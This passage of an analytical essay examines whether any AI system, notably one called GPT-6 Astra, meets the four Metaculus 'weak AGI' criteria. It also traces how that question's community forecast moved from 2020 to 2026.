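**"Just visual inputs."** Astra can read screenshots, so the model itself is suitable, but it is unclear what other information the harness gave it. A harness can read the game's memory and pass on Joe's exact coordinates, the room number or the number of keys. Any of these would make the game much easier for a model that has trouble judging distances, and a strict judge should reject a run that relied on them. General instructions, such as what each button does, seem harmless because a person would get them from the manual.

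The joystick and its single button allow 18 actions, including doing nothing. A model that chooses among these and decides how long to hold each one is using the "standard controls", even though software presses the buttons. Restoring saved games would raise the same problem as it does with Go-Explore. That problem does not arise if Astra played from the first room to the end of level 3 in one continuous game.

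A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it plays, so what it learns during a game exists only in its notes and in the record of earlier moves that the harness sends back to it. That still fits the ordinary meaning of "learn", since a person who keeps a map and stops walking into the same skull has learned something about the game.

A more serious objection is that Astra may have already known the layout. People have been writing guides to *Montezuma's Revenge* for decades, and Astra's training data probably includes some of these guides. A model that follows a remembered guide is not exploring the way RND had to. But the criterion does not forbid this, whereas the SAT criterion once limited the training data.

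There is also good evidence that Astra can learn a game without a guide. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize recruited people from the general public and recorded how many actions they needed to complete each level. With a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This measures how efficiently a player learns, not how quickly it reacts, so it doesn't show whether Astra can make difficult jumps.

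### Whether pausing breaks the time limit

Language models are slow compared with a video game. In the time Astra takes to respond to one screenshot, a skull could cross the room many times. The usual solution is to pause the game until the model responds.

Astra's run through the puzzle game *Portal* shows how much difference this makes. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze kept the game paused until the model sent its next sequence of inputs. The full recording lasts about 24 hours, and a version without the pauses lasts about two. If the same ratio applied to *Montezuma's Revenge* and the pauses counted, 100 hours would include about eight hours of play.

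Pausing arguably breaks the rule, since "real-time play" normally means that the game does not wait for the player. The Atari 2600 has no pause button, so pausing is not one of the standard controls. A player who can pause before every jump also has an advantage over a person at the console, who cannot.

The wording of the criterion and the research practice of the time both suggest that a system may pause the game. The criterion refers to the *equivalent* of 100 hours of real-time play, so it limits how much of the game a system plays. The reinforcement learning programs that the criterion was presumably written for also paused in a sense, because the software that runs Atari games for research advances only when the program has chosen its next action, and nobody counted the computing time in between. If pausing disqualified Astra, it would also disqualify every other program in the table.

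Researchers who test language models count in the same way. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues measure how quickly models play older video games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames to win the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*, and they convert this count to 44 minutes and 27 seconds at 60 frames per second.

If time is counted this way, the limit should be easy to meet. A player who spent five minutes in each of the 24 rooms would need only two hours. Failed attempts also have to count, since the system learns from them, though a video of one successful game would not include them. Even 50 failed games of an hour each would use only half of the allowed time.

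### Whether finishing a level means visiting every room

The main gap in the case for the Astra run is that finishing three levels does not show that the player visited every room. A player can finish level 1 after visiting 15 rooms, and one who wants to get through three levels has good reason to take a short route. Finishing two more levels does not help if the player skips the same parts of the pyramid each time.

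The criterion also leaves open whether one game has to include all 24 rooms. Level 1 has six doors but only four keys, and each key opens one door, so a player has to choose which two to leave shut. Burda and colleagues counted the rooms their program found over a whole training run, and Carlson counted them over an entire archive. The criterion asks a system to explore the rooms "based on" up to 100 hours of play, which is far longer than a single game, so it seems fair to combine the rooms from several games as long as they all fit within the 100 hours.

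A system that can get through level 3 could probably visit nine more rooms if asked, and a lenient judge might accept that, since the weak AGI question is about what a system is *able* to do. But the rule specifies a number of rooms, and the last few can be the hardest to find. RND often found 22 rooms but only periodically found all 24.

It would be easy to check whether Astra can pass this test. The game stores the current room's number, from 0 to 23, at a fixed memory address, and the researchers behind the 2016 pseudo-counts used it to record which rooms their program had visited. Someone could give Astra only the screen and the 18 actions, ask it to visit every room of level 1, and log the room number without showing it to the model. The log would also include the frame count, which must stay below 21.6 million.

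## Whether one system has already met all four criteria

No published record shows a single system passing all four tests, but people have argued since at least 2023 that weakly general AI already exists. Some thought the latest model could pass if anyone tried, and others thought the remaining tests no longer mattered.

### Arguments from 2023 to 2025

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) shared the latest forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Jonathan Yan asked in the comments why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI. Microsoft had claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, and Yan thought this was already more than "weak" implied. Erich Grunewald replied that the question was about its specific resolution criteria, and quoted them. GPT-4 clearly met only the SAT mathematics criterion. Its WinoGrande score was 2.5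 points too low, and nobody appears to have tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The software designer Andy Matuschak took a middle position in an undated note from about the same period. He called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. Although he recognised that the Metaculus criteria were stricter, he was fairly confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could already pass the first three tests. But it answered too slowly to play the game in real time. He suggested running it on a dedicated machine and having it produce a single token, the smallest unit of a model's output, for each move.

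Speed matters less if the game can pause between moves, as it does in most research on Atari games. But GPT-4 would also have had to judge distances from a picture, and OpenAI's Operator still struggled with spatial relationships two years later.

A LessWrong discussion, *Is weakly general AI already possible*, considered whether OpenAI could build a qualifying system if it wanted to. One participant reasoned that, if so, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when somebody would find it worthwhile to build one. Others thought the conversation test was still out of reach. One of them pointed out that a judge could start a board game by text, and GPT-4 was bad at most board games. Another participant, who had written a post on the Loebner test, considered the other three criteria relatively easy, but joked that a text-only system might fail to qualify only because it could not play the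 video game.

In 2025 koratkar, who tested Operator on a simplified platform game, described the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and Agent57. But GPT-3 could not play a video game from the screen, and Agent57 could not hold a conversation. Their combined abilities do not meet the criteria, because the question requires a unified system.

The write-up also calls the other three tests "long since saturated" and describes the conversation test as two hours long. The two-hour test is part of Metaculus's harder question, and nobody appears to have published a two-hour test.

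The write-up makes a better argument about the game. Older programs failed at it mainly because they had no model of the world for predicting where rewards might be, whereas newer systems have one. The author therefore thought that a larger version of Gato (a DeepMind network that handles text, images and games) or a modified DreamerV3 could probably get through the game without special training. The standard DreamerV3 has since reached about half the human reference score, after more than nine times the permitted play. A modified version might still succeed, but this result suggests that the engineering problems were harder than the author thought.

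### Ethan Mollick's tally

The best-known claim that AI had nearly met the criteria came from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, in a post on X on 14 February 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only "a classic Atari game". He added that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. He presumably meant that a company could bring about "weak AGI" by teaching a model to play one old video game.

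Both sites publish automated summaries of social media posts, and their own commentary is unreliable. The missing game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, but a second Blockchain.News summary suggests that it might be *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*, which both predate 1984 and which DQN had mastered by 2015.

The tally is wrong about GPT-3, which scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and well under 90% on WinoGrande. UNICORN was the first to pass 90% on WinoGrande.

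The SAT entry is right. GPT-4 passed comfortably, scoring at about the 89th percentile in mathematics, the only section that counts. Gentic.news confuses a percentage with a percentile when it writes that GPT-4 achieved "a 75% score on the SAT" and that this put it in the 75th percentile. It is unclear whether Mollick made the same mistake or only shortened the rule.

GPT-4.5 meets the conversation criterion only on the lenient reading, because Metaculus's administrators expect informed judges and GPT-4.5's were not. The tally should therefore have listed one test as passed, one as passed by a different model, one as disputed and one as still open.

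More fundamentally, the tally combines three models, while the question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. GPT-3 handled only text, so it could not have read images of exam pages or seen the game. GPT-4, which has the fullest record, passed the SAT test and fooled more than half of its judges when they talked with one partner at a time, but it narrowly missed the Winograd threshold. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, so outside researchers can no longer give it the remaining tests.

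Mollick could reply that a company's later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones. That assumption is safe for mathematics and for working out what pronouns refer to, but less safe for imitating people, because developers mostly train their models to be useful assistants. GPT-4o, which was newer than GPT-4, did no better than ELIZA when given a basic prompt.

Mollick repeated the tally on 10 March in response to a post by Stefan Schubert. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the point was that Metaculus users now expected weak AGI later than they had before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That can be true only of the last months before the release, because the date forecast in 2026 was much earlier than the one forecast in early 2022. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a median of January 2026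 for early 2023 and October 2042 for about a year earlier.

The last test to be passed sets the date, so the forecast could move later even while AI was passing the other three. Forecasters who had expected language models to master the game soon after the written tests had reason to push their dates back when that did not happen.

### How GPT-6 Astra stands on the four tests

Mollick posted his tally about six months before GPT-6 Astra played through three levels of *Montezuma's Revenge*. That run makes Astra the best-documented candidate to be a single system that meets all four criteria. In the table, "shown" means that a published Astra result clearly fits the criterion's wording.

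| Criterion | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No published Turing test of Astra. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did better than real people with lay judges. | Disputed. Astra would very likely pass with lay judges, but its chances with informed ones are unknown. |
| Winograd schemas | No published WinoGrande score. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. | Very likely but not shown |
| SAT mathematics | No published score from page images. GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023, mostly from text. | Very likely but not shown |
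| *Montezuma's Revenge* | A video of play through level 3, without a room count or a complete log. | Disputed |

Astra has no "shown" in any row. For the two written tests, this reflects a lack of documentation rather than ability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in March 2025 he expected AI models to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of problems that can occupy professional mathematicians for hours or days. They reached 94% by September. It would be very surprising if a leading model of that period could not reach the 75th percentile on a school exam, even when working from photographs.

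Astra probably also counts as unified. The same model can read an exam page, explain its answer and describe what is on a game screen. It would need different instructions for each test, such as a persona for the conversation and a list of controls for the game, but a person would need instructions too. A judge would have more reason to object if the harness did part of the work, for example by planning Joe's route.

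The game is harder to assess, because Astra's record in other games is mixed. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports on a 141-hour test in *Minecraft*, a game about building and survival in a huge open world. Astra got further than any other AI system, but it spent several hours growing potatoes after an enemy called a Creeper blew it up. The comparison is loose, because *Minecraft* is much larger than a pyramid of 24 rooms. Still, a player who retreats to a safe routine after a setback may never visit the dangerous rooms off the main route. A direct instruction to enter every room might prevent this.

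### Why nobody has run the tests

Money is not the main obstacle. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of Astra's run through *Portal* at $571, for about two hours of actual play. At that rate, ten hours of *Montezuma's Revenge* would cost about $2,900, and the full 100 hours about $29,000. The 62.5 hours of judging for a strict conversation test would cost $7,500 if the expert judges earned $100 an hour and the human witnesses $20. The two written tests would cost very little.

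Nobody has much to gain from testing one system on all four criteria. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so no organiser recruits judges every year. Researchers get little credit for showing that a 2026 model can solve problems that 2023 models could nearly solve. AI companies prefer to report results on tests that separate their newest model from its rivals, and WinoGrande and the SAT no longer do that. In 2023, a LessWrong participant was already wondering when OpenAI would find the work worthwhile.

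Forecasters have the clearest interest in an answer, and Metaculus rewards them mainly with points. Someone who has forecast an early date would score better if the question resolved soon, but few people would spend several thousand dollars to improve a score. Traders in a prediction market with large sums at stake would have a stronger reason to pay for the tests, but also a reason to design them in their own favour.

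A developer could avoid the expense by stating that its system meets the four criteria, but no company appears to have done so. A claim to have built AGI would be too general for the rule, and companies have been reluctant to make even that claim. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved as "No", as did a question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release.

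### Reading the question by its letter or its spirit

People who disagree about whether weak AGI has arrived often agree about what the models can do. They differ on whether to apply the four criteria exactly as written or to ask whether the kind of AI the criteria were meant to detect now exists.

The main argument for applying the criteria literally is fairness to forecasters. More than a thousand people have entered dates for an event with a written definition, and they can be scored fairly only against that definition. Even koratkar, who favours following the spirit of the criteria, concedes that criteria have to be precise for this reason.

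The variety of the tests is also an argument against waiving the video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Scott Alexander wrote in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) that the task was easier than being fully human-level, but that a system would need some kind of impressive general intelligence "to succeed at so many unlike domains". If he is right, a judge who waives the game, the test that differs most from the others, removes much of the evidence for generality. Language models passed the exam years before they could get past a skull in the game, which suggests that the game measured something the written tests missed.

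The argument for judging the question by its spirit is that nobody cares about these tests for their own sake. In the 2023 forum thread, David Mathers described them as technical benchmarks that people presume to go along with the transformative abilities they actually care about. If a benchmark stops tracking those abilities, it gives the wrong date for their arrival. By late 2026, AI models were solving research-level mathematics, and it would be strange to deny them even *weak* generality because nobody had checked how many rooms they could explore in Montezuma's Revenge.

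The write-up on Operator treats the system as visually impaired and looks for conditions in which it could succeed. People do not consider someone with poor eyesight less intelligent for failing at a video game. This is a fair point about intelligence, but the criterion requires play from "just visual inputs", so seeing is part of the task.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* makes a broader case that AI has met the spirit of the criteria. It answers yes to its title question, saying "the evidence is clear". It treats Turing's game as a test of whether machines have the flexible, general competence of human thought, and cites GPT-4.5's 73% win rate as evidence. It also acknowledges that many experts disagree. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely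 or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Resolving the question by its spirit is difficult because Metaculus needs a date, and supporters of this approach give different ones. The write-up on Operator dates the event to 2020, while Yan and Matuschak thought that GPT-4 had qualified in 2023. This approach could also delay resolution. Mathers pointed out that the criteria do not require a system to automate all labour or scientific research, so someone who thinks AGI should mean that could refuse to resolve the question even after a system had passed every test.

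The question's literal wording is therefore the better basis for resolving it, but the phrase "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" has no single literal meaning. The administrators interpreted it by looking at how the contest worked in practice. They made the criterion stricter by appealing to the purpose of the test.

### The Manifold market and the question's current status

Victor Li opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. He would judge by the spirit of the criteria, resolving the market as a yes if he believed that a system qualified and most industry experts agreed. In March 2025 traders put the chance at 29%.

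The traders disagreed about which criteria AI had yet to meet. One wrote that it had met everything except the Turing test, which he called "beyond trivial", and unification. Another answered that no AI had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required degree. A third asked how the market would resolve if experts agreed that a system was weak AGI even though it definitely could not solve the game. Li's rule seems to imply that the market would resolve yes if he agreed with the experts. The traders were therefore betting partly on what AI could do and partly on the opinions of Li and an undefined group of experts.

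Li planned to settle the market on 1 January 2026, but it is unclear how he resolved it. His rule made a "no" resolution more likely, since many experts were reluctant to call any current system AGI. Even a "yes" would have been weak evidence that one system had met all four criteria.

The Metaculus question was still open in July 2026, when it had 682 comments and about 1,800 forecasters. There is no sign that it has resolved since. As of December 2026, neither Aguirre nor the administrators appear to have ruled on Astra or called on the two AI experts who would help settle a dispute.

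Because the answer is backdated, the date may already have passed even though there has been no ruling. A later decision in Astra's favour could set the date in the autumn of 2026. Further tests would probably be needed first, and the administrators would then have to decide whether the September video or the later results counted as the first public description of the system.

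## How the median date moved, 2020 to 2026

The median date for weakly general AI was about thirty years away in early 2020 and thirteen months away by late July 2026. Most of this reduction happened between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. From early 2025 to June 2026, the date moved later.

The table combines saved copies of Metaculus pages with median dates that journalists, bloggers and forum users wrote down at the time. The most detailed record for 2022 is New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose author kept checking the forecast and adding the new date. The last column shows the time from the day of each reading to the median date. Where a reading gives only a year for the median, the time is calculated to the middle of that year.

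| Date of reading | Median date | Quartiles | Forecasters | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | About 20 | About 30 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | – | About 12 |
| November 2020 | 2032 | – | – | About 12 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – | About 26 |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | – | – | About 21 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | 354 | About 14 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | – | – | About 11 |
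| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | – | – | 9.8 |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | – | – | 6.6 |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | – | – | 6.7 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | – | – | About 6 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | – | – | 4.9 |
| Spring or early summer 2023 | January 2026 | – | 747 | About 2.7 |
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 10 September 2025 – 5 October 2029 | 1,554 | 2.0 |
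| Early 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 1 September 2025 – 8 May 2029 | 1,581 | About 1.7 |
| 26 June 2025 | 3 February 2027 | – | – | 1.6 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 – 9 May 2030 | 1,663 | 1.8 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026 – 5 June 2030 | 1,674 | 1.6 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | – | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | – | – | About 2.0 |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | – | – | About 2.1 |
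| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 – March 2032 | About 1,700 | 2.0 |
| 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 – 1 November 2029 | About 1,800 | 1.1 |

The copy with 1,581 forecasters is undated, so its place in the table is based on the number of forecasters. If people joined at a steady rate, it dates from about February 2025. Search tools list the final copy under both 26 July and 26 October 2026, but July is right, because a search index already held the same figures on 26 July.

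### A fall and a rise before 2022

The median was 2050 in early 2020, when about twenty people had entered a forecast, according to The Decoder. By August, a few months after the question opened, it was 2032, according to Greg Colbourn, a commenter on Leong's April 2022 post. Another commenter also gives 2032 as the median in November 2020.

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, between the time the median was 2050 and the time it was 2032. GPT-3 is a plausible cause of the change, since it scored nearly 90% on the original Winograd schemas, but the timing is the only evidence for this. There were so few forecasters that a handful of new ones could have moved the median by years without any news.

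By October 2021 the date had gone back up to 2047. Colbourn wondered whether people were disappointed that OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4. In a comment on Leong's March 2023 post, the writer Gwern noted that the median for the harder question on general AI had also drifted later throughout 2021, even though Gwern thought research from that year strongly supported the idea that larger models keep getting better.

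The question's new title, "weakly general AI", is a poor explanation for the rise in the median date. It sounds more modest than the old title, so anyone who went by the title alone should have expected an earlier date.

### April 2022

In early 2022 the median date was still in 2042. Leong reported 2036 on 12 April, and Astral Codex Ten reported 2033 on 18 April. New Savanna gave the median on 21 April as 30 January 2032.

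Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called this the sharpest correction in the question's history. He also warned against exaggerating its importance, because the date had been about the same in 2020. Forecasters had moved away from 2032 over a year and a half, then returned to it in a few weeks.

Alexander linked the fall to three recent announcements. OpenAI had presented DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and Google had presented the language model PaLM. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper suggested that developers could train better models with the same computing power. Leong also assumed that recent papers were responsible.

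PaLM did well on WinoGrande without special training, which brought the Winograd criterion closer for general-purpose models. Chinchilla gave a reason to expect better language models soon. DALL·E 2 could matter only as a sign of general progress, because none of the tests involves drawing pictures. The question cannot resolve until a system learns *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none of the three results had anything to do with that.

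Alexander did not consider the announcements bigger than GPT-3 or the first DALL·E, and he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous decade. Yet forecasters had responded by cutting the remaining time in half, from about twenty years to about ten. If they did the same for the next three results of that size, the date would be only fifteen months away.

Alexander therefore considered a social explanation. At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, had posted on the forum LessWrong that he expected unfriendly AI fairly soon and that it would probably kill everyone. Many people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which members of a small group adopt one another's conclusions and then treat their agreement as evidence, but he said he did not know whether that sort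 of thing moves forecasts.

### New forecasters or new opinions

In the comments on Leong's post, the economist Basil Halperin pointed out that the median could have moved either because existing users changed their minds or because new users predicting earlier dates joined. The number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, and another commenter thought about sixty of the new ones had arrived in the last few days.

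A rough calculation shows how much the newcomers could have done by themselves. Suppose that everyone counts equally and that all 70 newcomers chose a median before 2036. For the combined median to reach 2036, half of the 354 forecasters, or 177, must have a date that early. The newcomers supply 70 of these, which leaves 107 of the original 284:

107 ÷ 284 ≈ 38%

When the combined median was 2042, half of the original users had dates before 2042, so quite possibly 38% already had dates before 2036. In that case, the median could have fallen by six years without anyone changing their mind. The real newcomers were surely less uniform than this, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which increases the newcomers' effect.

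Halperin pointed out that the distinction would not matter in a real-money market, where both kinds of change are equally informative. On a site without stakes, a newcomer may be an expert drawn by the news or a worried reader following the crowd. The commenter who had counted the recent arrivals suspected that hype and panic had brought many of them, but was unsure what to think.

New Savanna's readings show how sensitive the median was that week. At about 2 p.m. on 19 April it was in November 2032, and by 4:42 p.m. it was 14 June 2032. This change of about five months in under three hours probably came from a few new forecasts rather than events in AI research. As a rule of thumb, about √*n* new forecasts could substantially change the community prediction on a question with *n* forecasters, or about 19 new forecasts for 354 forecasters.

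### Gato

David Johnston, who had forecast on the weak AGI question, gave the clearest explanation for a change of date in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). His reason concerned Gato, a single DeepMind network for text, images and games that appeared in May 2022.

Johnston had mainly doubted whether anyone would try to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. If no researchers took an interest in this, the first qualifying system might appear long after it became possible. Gato removed most of this doubt because it did both kinds of task. Johnston's forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 after the news. He said he also deferred somewhat to the community.

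This is a much better reason than general excitement because it concerns the requirement that one system pass all four tests. But Johnston may have dropped his original doubt too soon. More than four years after Gato, AI models were far beyond the level of the written tests, and nobody had yet published results for one system on all four.

The dated readings fit the view that Gato influenced many forecasters. Between 21 April and 19 June 2022 the median moved from January 2032 to January 2029. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* puts the June median even earlier, at October 2028, based on 1,540 predictions by 497 people. But that was 143 more forecasters than in mid-April, an increase of 40%, so newcomers may again account for part of the change.

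Transpolitica argues that significant changes in the dates matter more than the exact dates. Such changes are worth noticing, but the events of 2022 complicate this advice because a reader who doesn't know who made the new forecasts can't tell how much of a change is a response to new evidence.

### Whether forecasters should have seen it coming

Yudkowsky mocked these falls on Twitter. He said that other people were updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" and that Gato had not changed his own view. His criticism rests on the sound principle that a forecaster who already expects to name an earlier date next year has a reason to name it now.

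Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, agreed that the community should have moved its forecast sooner, because Gato only combined components that others had already published. Johnston's explanation is a partial answer, since it was uncertain until Gato whether a major laboratory would bother to combine those components.

Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had not submitted dated probabilities of his own, so nobody could check whether he would have done better. It is easy to call a change predictable after it has happened, and without an earlier forecast on record, Yudkowsky could not show that he had predicted this one.

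Yudkowsky also asked, half seriously, whether a Metaculus forecast of what the forecast would be in three years might be saner. Metaculus had already tried something similar with *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), which asked users to predict the date that the site's top forecasters would give for the first AGI. The question opened in July 2020, a month before the harder question on general AI, so it presumably referred to what is now the weak AGI question.

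The question, which asked people to predict the forecast itself, closed on 26 April 2022, just after that month's fall. Its 81 forecasters had a median of May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The answer was June 2030, eleven months before the lower quartile, so the forecast fell much further in the next two months than they had expected.

That partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint that users changed their forecasts too late. But a single miss is weak evidence of a general failing, since one outcome in four should come before a well-calibrated forecaster's lower quartile. Some of the 81 may also have entered their forecasts in 2020 and never revised them.

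### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A month earlier, the median was in 2028, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an article comparing several sets of AI forecasts. On 9 December, New Savanna recorded a median of 30 October 2027. The median therefore moved two to fourteen months earlier in the weeks around the release.

The forecast had also fallen before ChatGPT's release. It stood at 21 March 2029 in early July and was in 2028 by the end of October, a shift of at least two and a half months. ChatGPT may have sped up the decline, but the readings are too far apart to measure its effect.

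GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Ten days later Leong wrote that the community expected weak AGI in a little over two years. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, by which time 747 people had forecast. (Its article mentions GPT-4, and a repost of The Decoder's text dates from 18 July 2023, so the reading must come from between March and July.)

Forecasters moved the median date from October 2042 to January 2026, almost seventeen years earlier, in about one year. The Decoder describes the fall as 25 years within a year, but the median for weakly general AI fell that far only over the whole period since early 2020. The median for the harder question did fall that far in a year, from the middle of 2057 to October 2031.

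The Decoder wrote that advances in language models were "probably" the reason the median moved. GPT-4 is a more plausible cause than DALL·E 2, because it reached the required SAT score and nearly reached the required WinoGrande score. Still, The Decoder was interpreting the change from outside, whereas Johnston had described his own change of mind.

An anonymous commenter on Leong's 2023 post defended people who changed their forecasts this late. The commenter said that news about AI had the same breathless tone before and after the models became good, and compared it to the promotion of cryptocurrency scams. Most people could tell GPT-4 from an overpraised product such as IBM's Watson only by using it. If that is right, public access was new evidence even to someone who had read all the papers.

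The lowest exact median date before 2026 is 18 October 2025. Victor Li's prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, lists it as the Metaculus median when Li created the market, but the day of that reading is unknown.

Some readers tried to predict when AI would arrive by extrapolating the fall in the median date. Under Leong's post, a commenter called Gabe M fitted a straight line to the forecast history of the harder question. The forecast date was moving 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year, and on that trend it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to data from 2022 onwards gave a rate of 16 years per year and a match on 31 October 2023.

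Both days passed, and in late October 2025 the harder question's median was still June 2033. A commenter, dsj, had warned that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance. The same data also fit a single steep drop in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat, noisy period.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

After the spring of 2023, the median date stopped falling by years at a time. In December 2024 the median on Metaculus was 11 December 2026, eleven months later than The Decoder's figure. In early 2025 Metaculus users moved it two months earlier, to 14 October 2026. Over the next sixteen months or so, the median moved twenty months later, to 23 June 2028.

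The median date moved later unevenly. Forecasters moved it later between June and July 2025, then slightly earlier in August. The largest change between two readings was from 31 August to 30 October, when the median moved 181 days later.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to a mixed reception. Three weeks later, the median date on Metaculus was 19 April 2027, thirteen days earlier than in mid-July, though the upper quartile had moved 27 days later between July and August, a small shift towards pessimism. GPT-5 may still have caused the median's move to later dates in the autumn, if forecasters needed longer to judge the model, or something else may have changed their minds.

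From the end of October 2025 to June 2026, the median date stayed about two years away throughout. It was 717 days away on 30 October and 734 days away on 20 June, when Metaculus showed 23 June 2028. Over those 233 days, the date moved 250 days later.

A median date normally moves somewhat later as time passes without the event. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the weak AGI question's median moved more than sixteen months later, but the harder question's median moved five months earlier, from July 2033 to February 2033. If forecasters had simply become more pessimistic about AI, both dates should have moved later.

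More likely, forecasters came to see an obstacle in the weak AGI question itself. By March 2026 Ethan Mollick was telling his followers that only the Atari game test remained to be passed, and AI companies had shown little interest in it. Forecasters who expected general progress to continue could still have doubted that anyone would soon teach a leading model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, or run the other tests in the required form. This is an inference from the two dates. The questions have different groups of forecasters, which could also explain some of the difference.

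Rule changes do not explain why the median date moved later. When Metaculus removed the limit on SAT exams in the training data, the question became easier to resolve, which should have moved the date earlier.

The forecast became more uncertain as the median moved later. Between December 2024 and June 2026, the lower quartile moved 14 months later, the median 18 months and the upper quartile 29 months. The distance between the quartiles increased from about four years to more than five. In June 2026 forecasters still gave a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system would appear within five months, but they gave the 2030s a much higher probability than before.

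### The fall of summer 2026

The trend then reversed. Between 20 June and 26 July 2026, the Metaculus median moved 294 days earlier, to 3 September 2027. The time remaining until the median date fell from 734 days to 404, with 36 days of that drop due to the passage of time.

The upper quartile changed most, moving 28 months earlier, from March 2032 to 1 November 2029. The lower quartile moved only seven weeks earlier, from 11 November to 23 September 2026, because it was already too close to move much further. The two quartiles were now about three years apart, the narrowest spread of any reading in the table. People who had expected a long delay must have revised their forecasts, or newcomers who did not expect one must have joined.

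This time the harder question's median also fell, by 27 months, from February 2033 to 8 November 2030. The estimated gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI had shrunk too, from 32.8 months in late October 2025 to 28.1. Together, these changes suggest that forecasters revised their view of AI progress in general, rather than reacting to something specific to the four tests.

Users were also paying more attention. The question gained 65 comments between the June and July readings, compared with an average of about eight a month over the previous six and a half years. The number of forecasters rose too, but Metaculus rounds it to the nearest hundred, so the increase could be a few people or more than a hundred.

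Several advances in AI mathematics came at about the same time. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviewed her January predictions for the year five months before they were due. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete had seemed too cautious. Then, amid reports that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had also been wrong to predict that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. On closer examination, that case was more ambiguous.

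Her post shows that at least one experienced forecaster was revising her view of AI upwards that summer. She does not discuss the weak AGI question in it, and mathematical proofs do not satisfy any of the question's criteria beyond those that earlier models had already met or nearly met. The theorems are therefore linked to the median date only by timing. They could plausibly have moved it only if forecasters took the proofs as a sign that AI would soon pass the remaining tests, or that a developer would finally make the effort to run them.

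GPT-6 Astra's run through *Montezuma's Revenge* cannot have contributed to the fall in the median date, because Joey Krug did not release the video until September. The July forecast gave a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system would appear by 23 September.

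## What the median date measures

In July 2026 forecasters gave an even chance that Metaculus would eventually record a date no later than 3 September 2027. For that to happen, someone has to show, or credibly state, that one AI system can do all four tasks, and the administrators have to accept the evidence under some reading of the rules, so the existence of a capable system is not enough. Forecasters who never read the rules may have had something else in mind, such as a machine that thinks like a person.

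Two invented forecasters show how much a single number can hide. Both estimate the chance that the event will happen by the end of 2027. Ana is 95% sure that a system with all four abilities will exist by then. If it does, she gives a 60% chance that somebody will show the abilities together, and then an 80% chance that the administrators will accept the result. Ben gives only a 50% chance that the system will exist, but he is almost certain that people would test it and that the result would count:

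Ana: 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.456

Ben: 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.456

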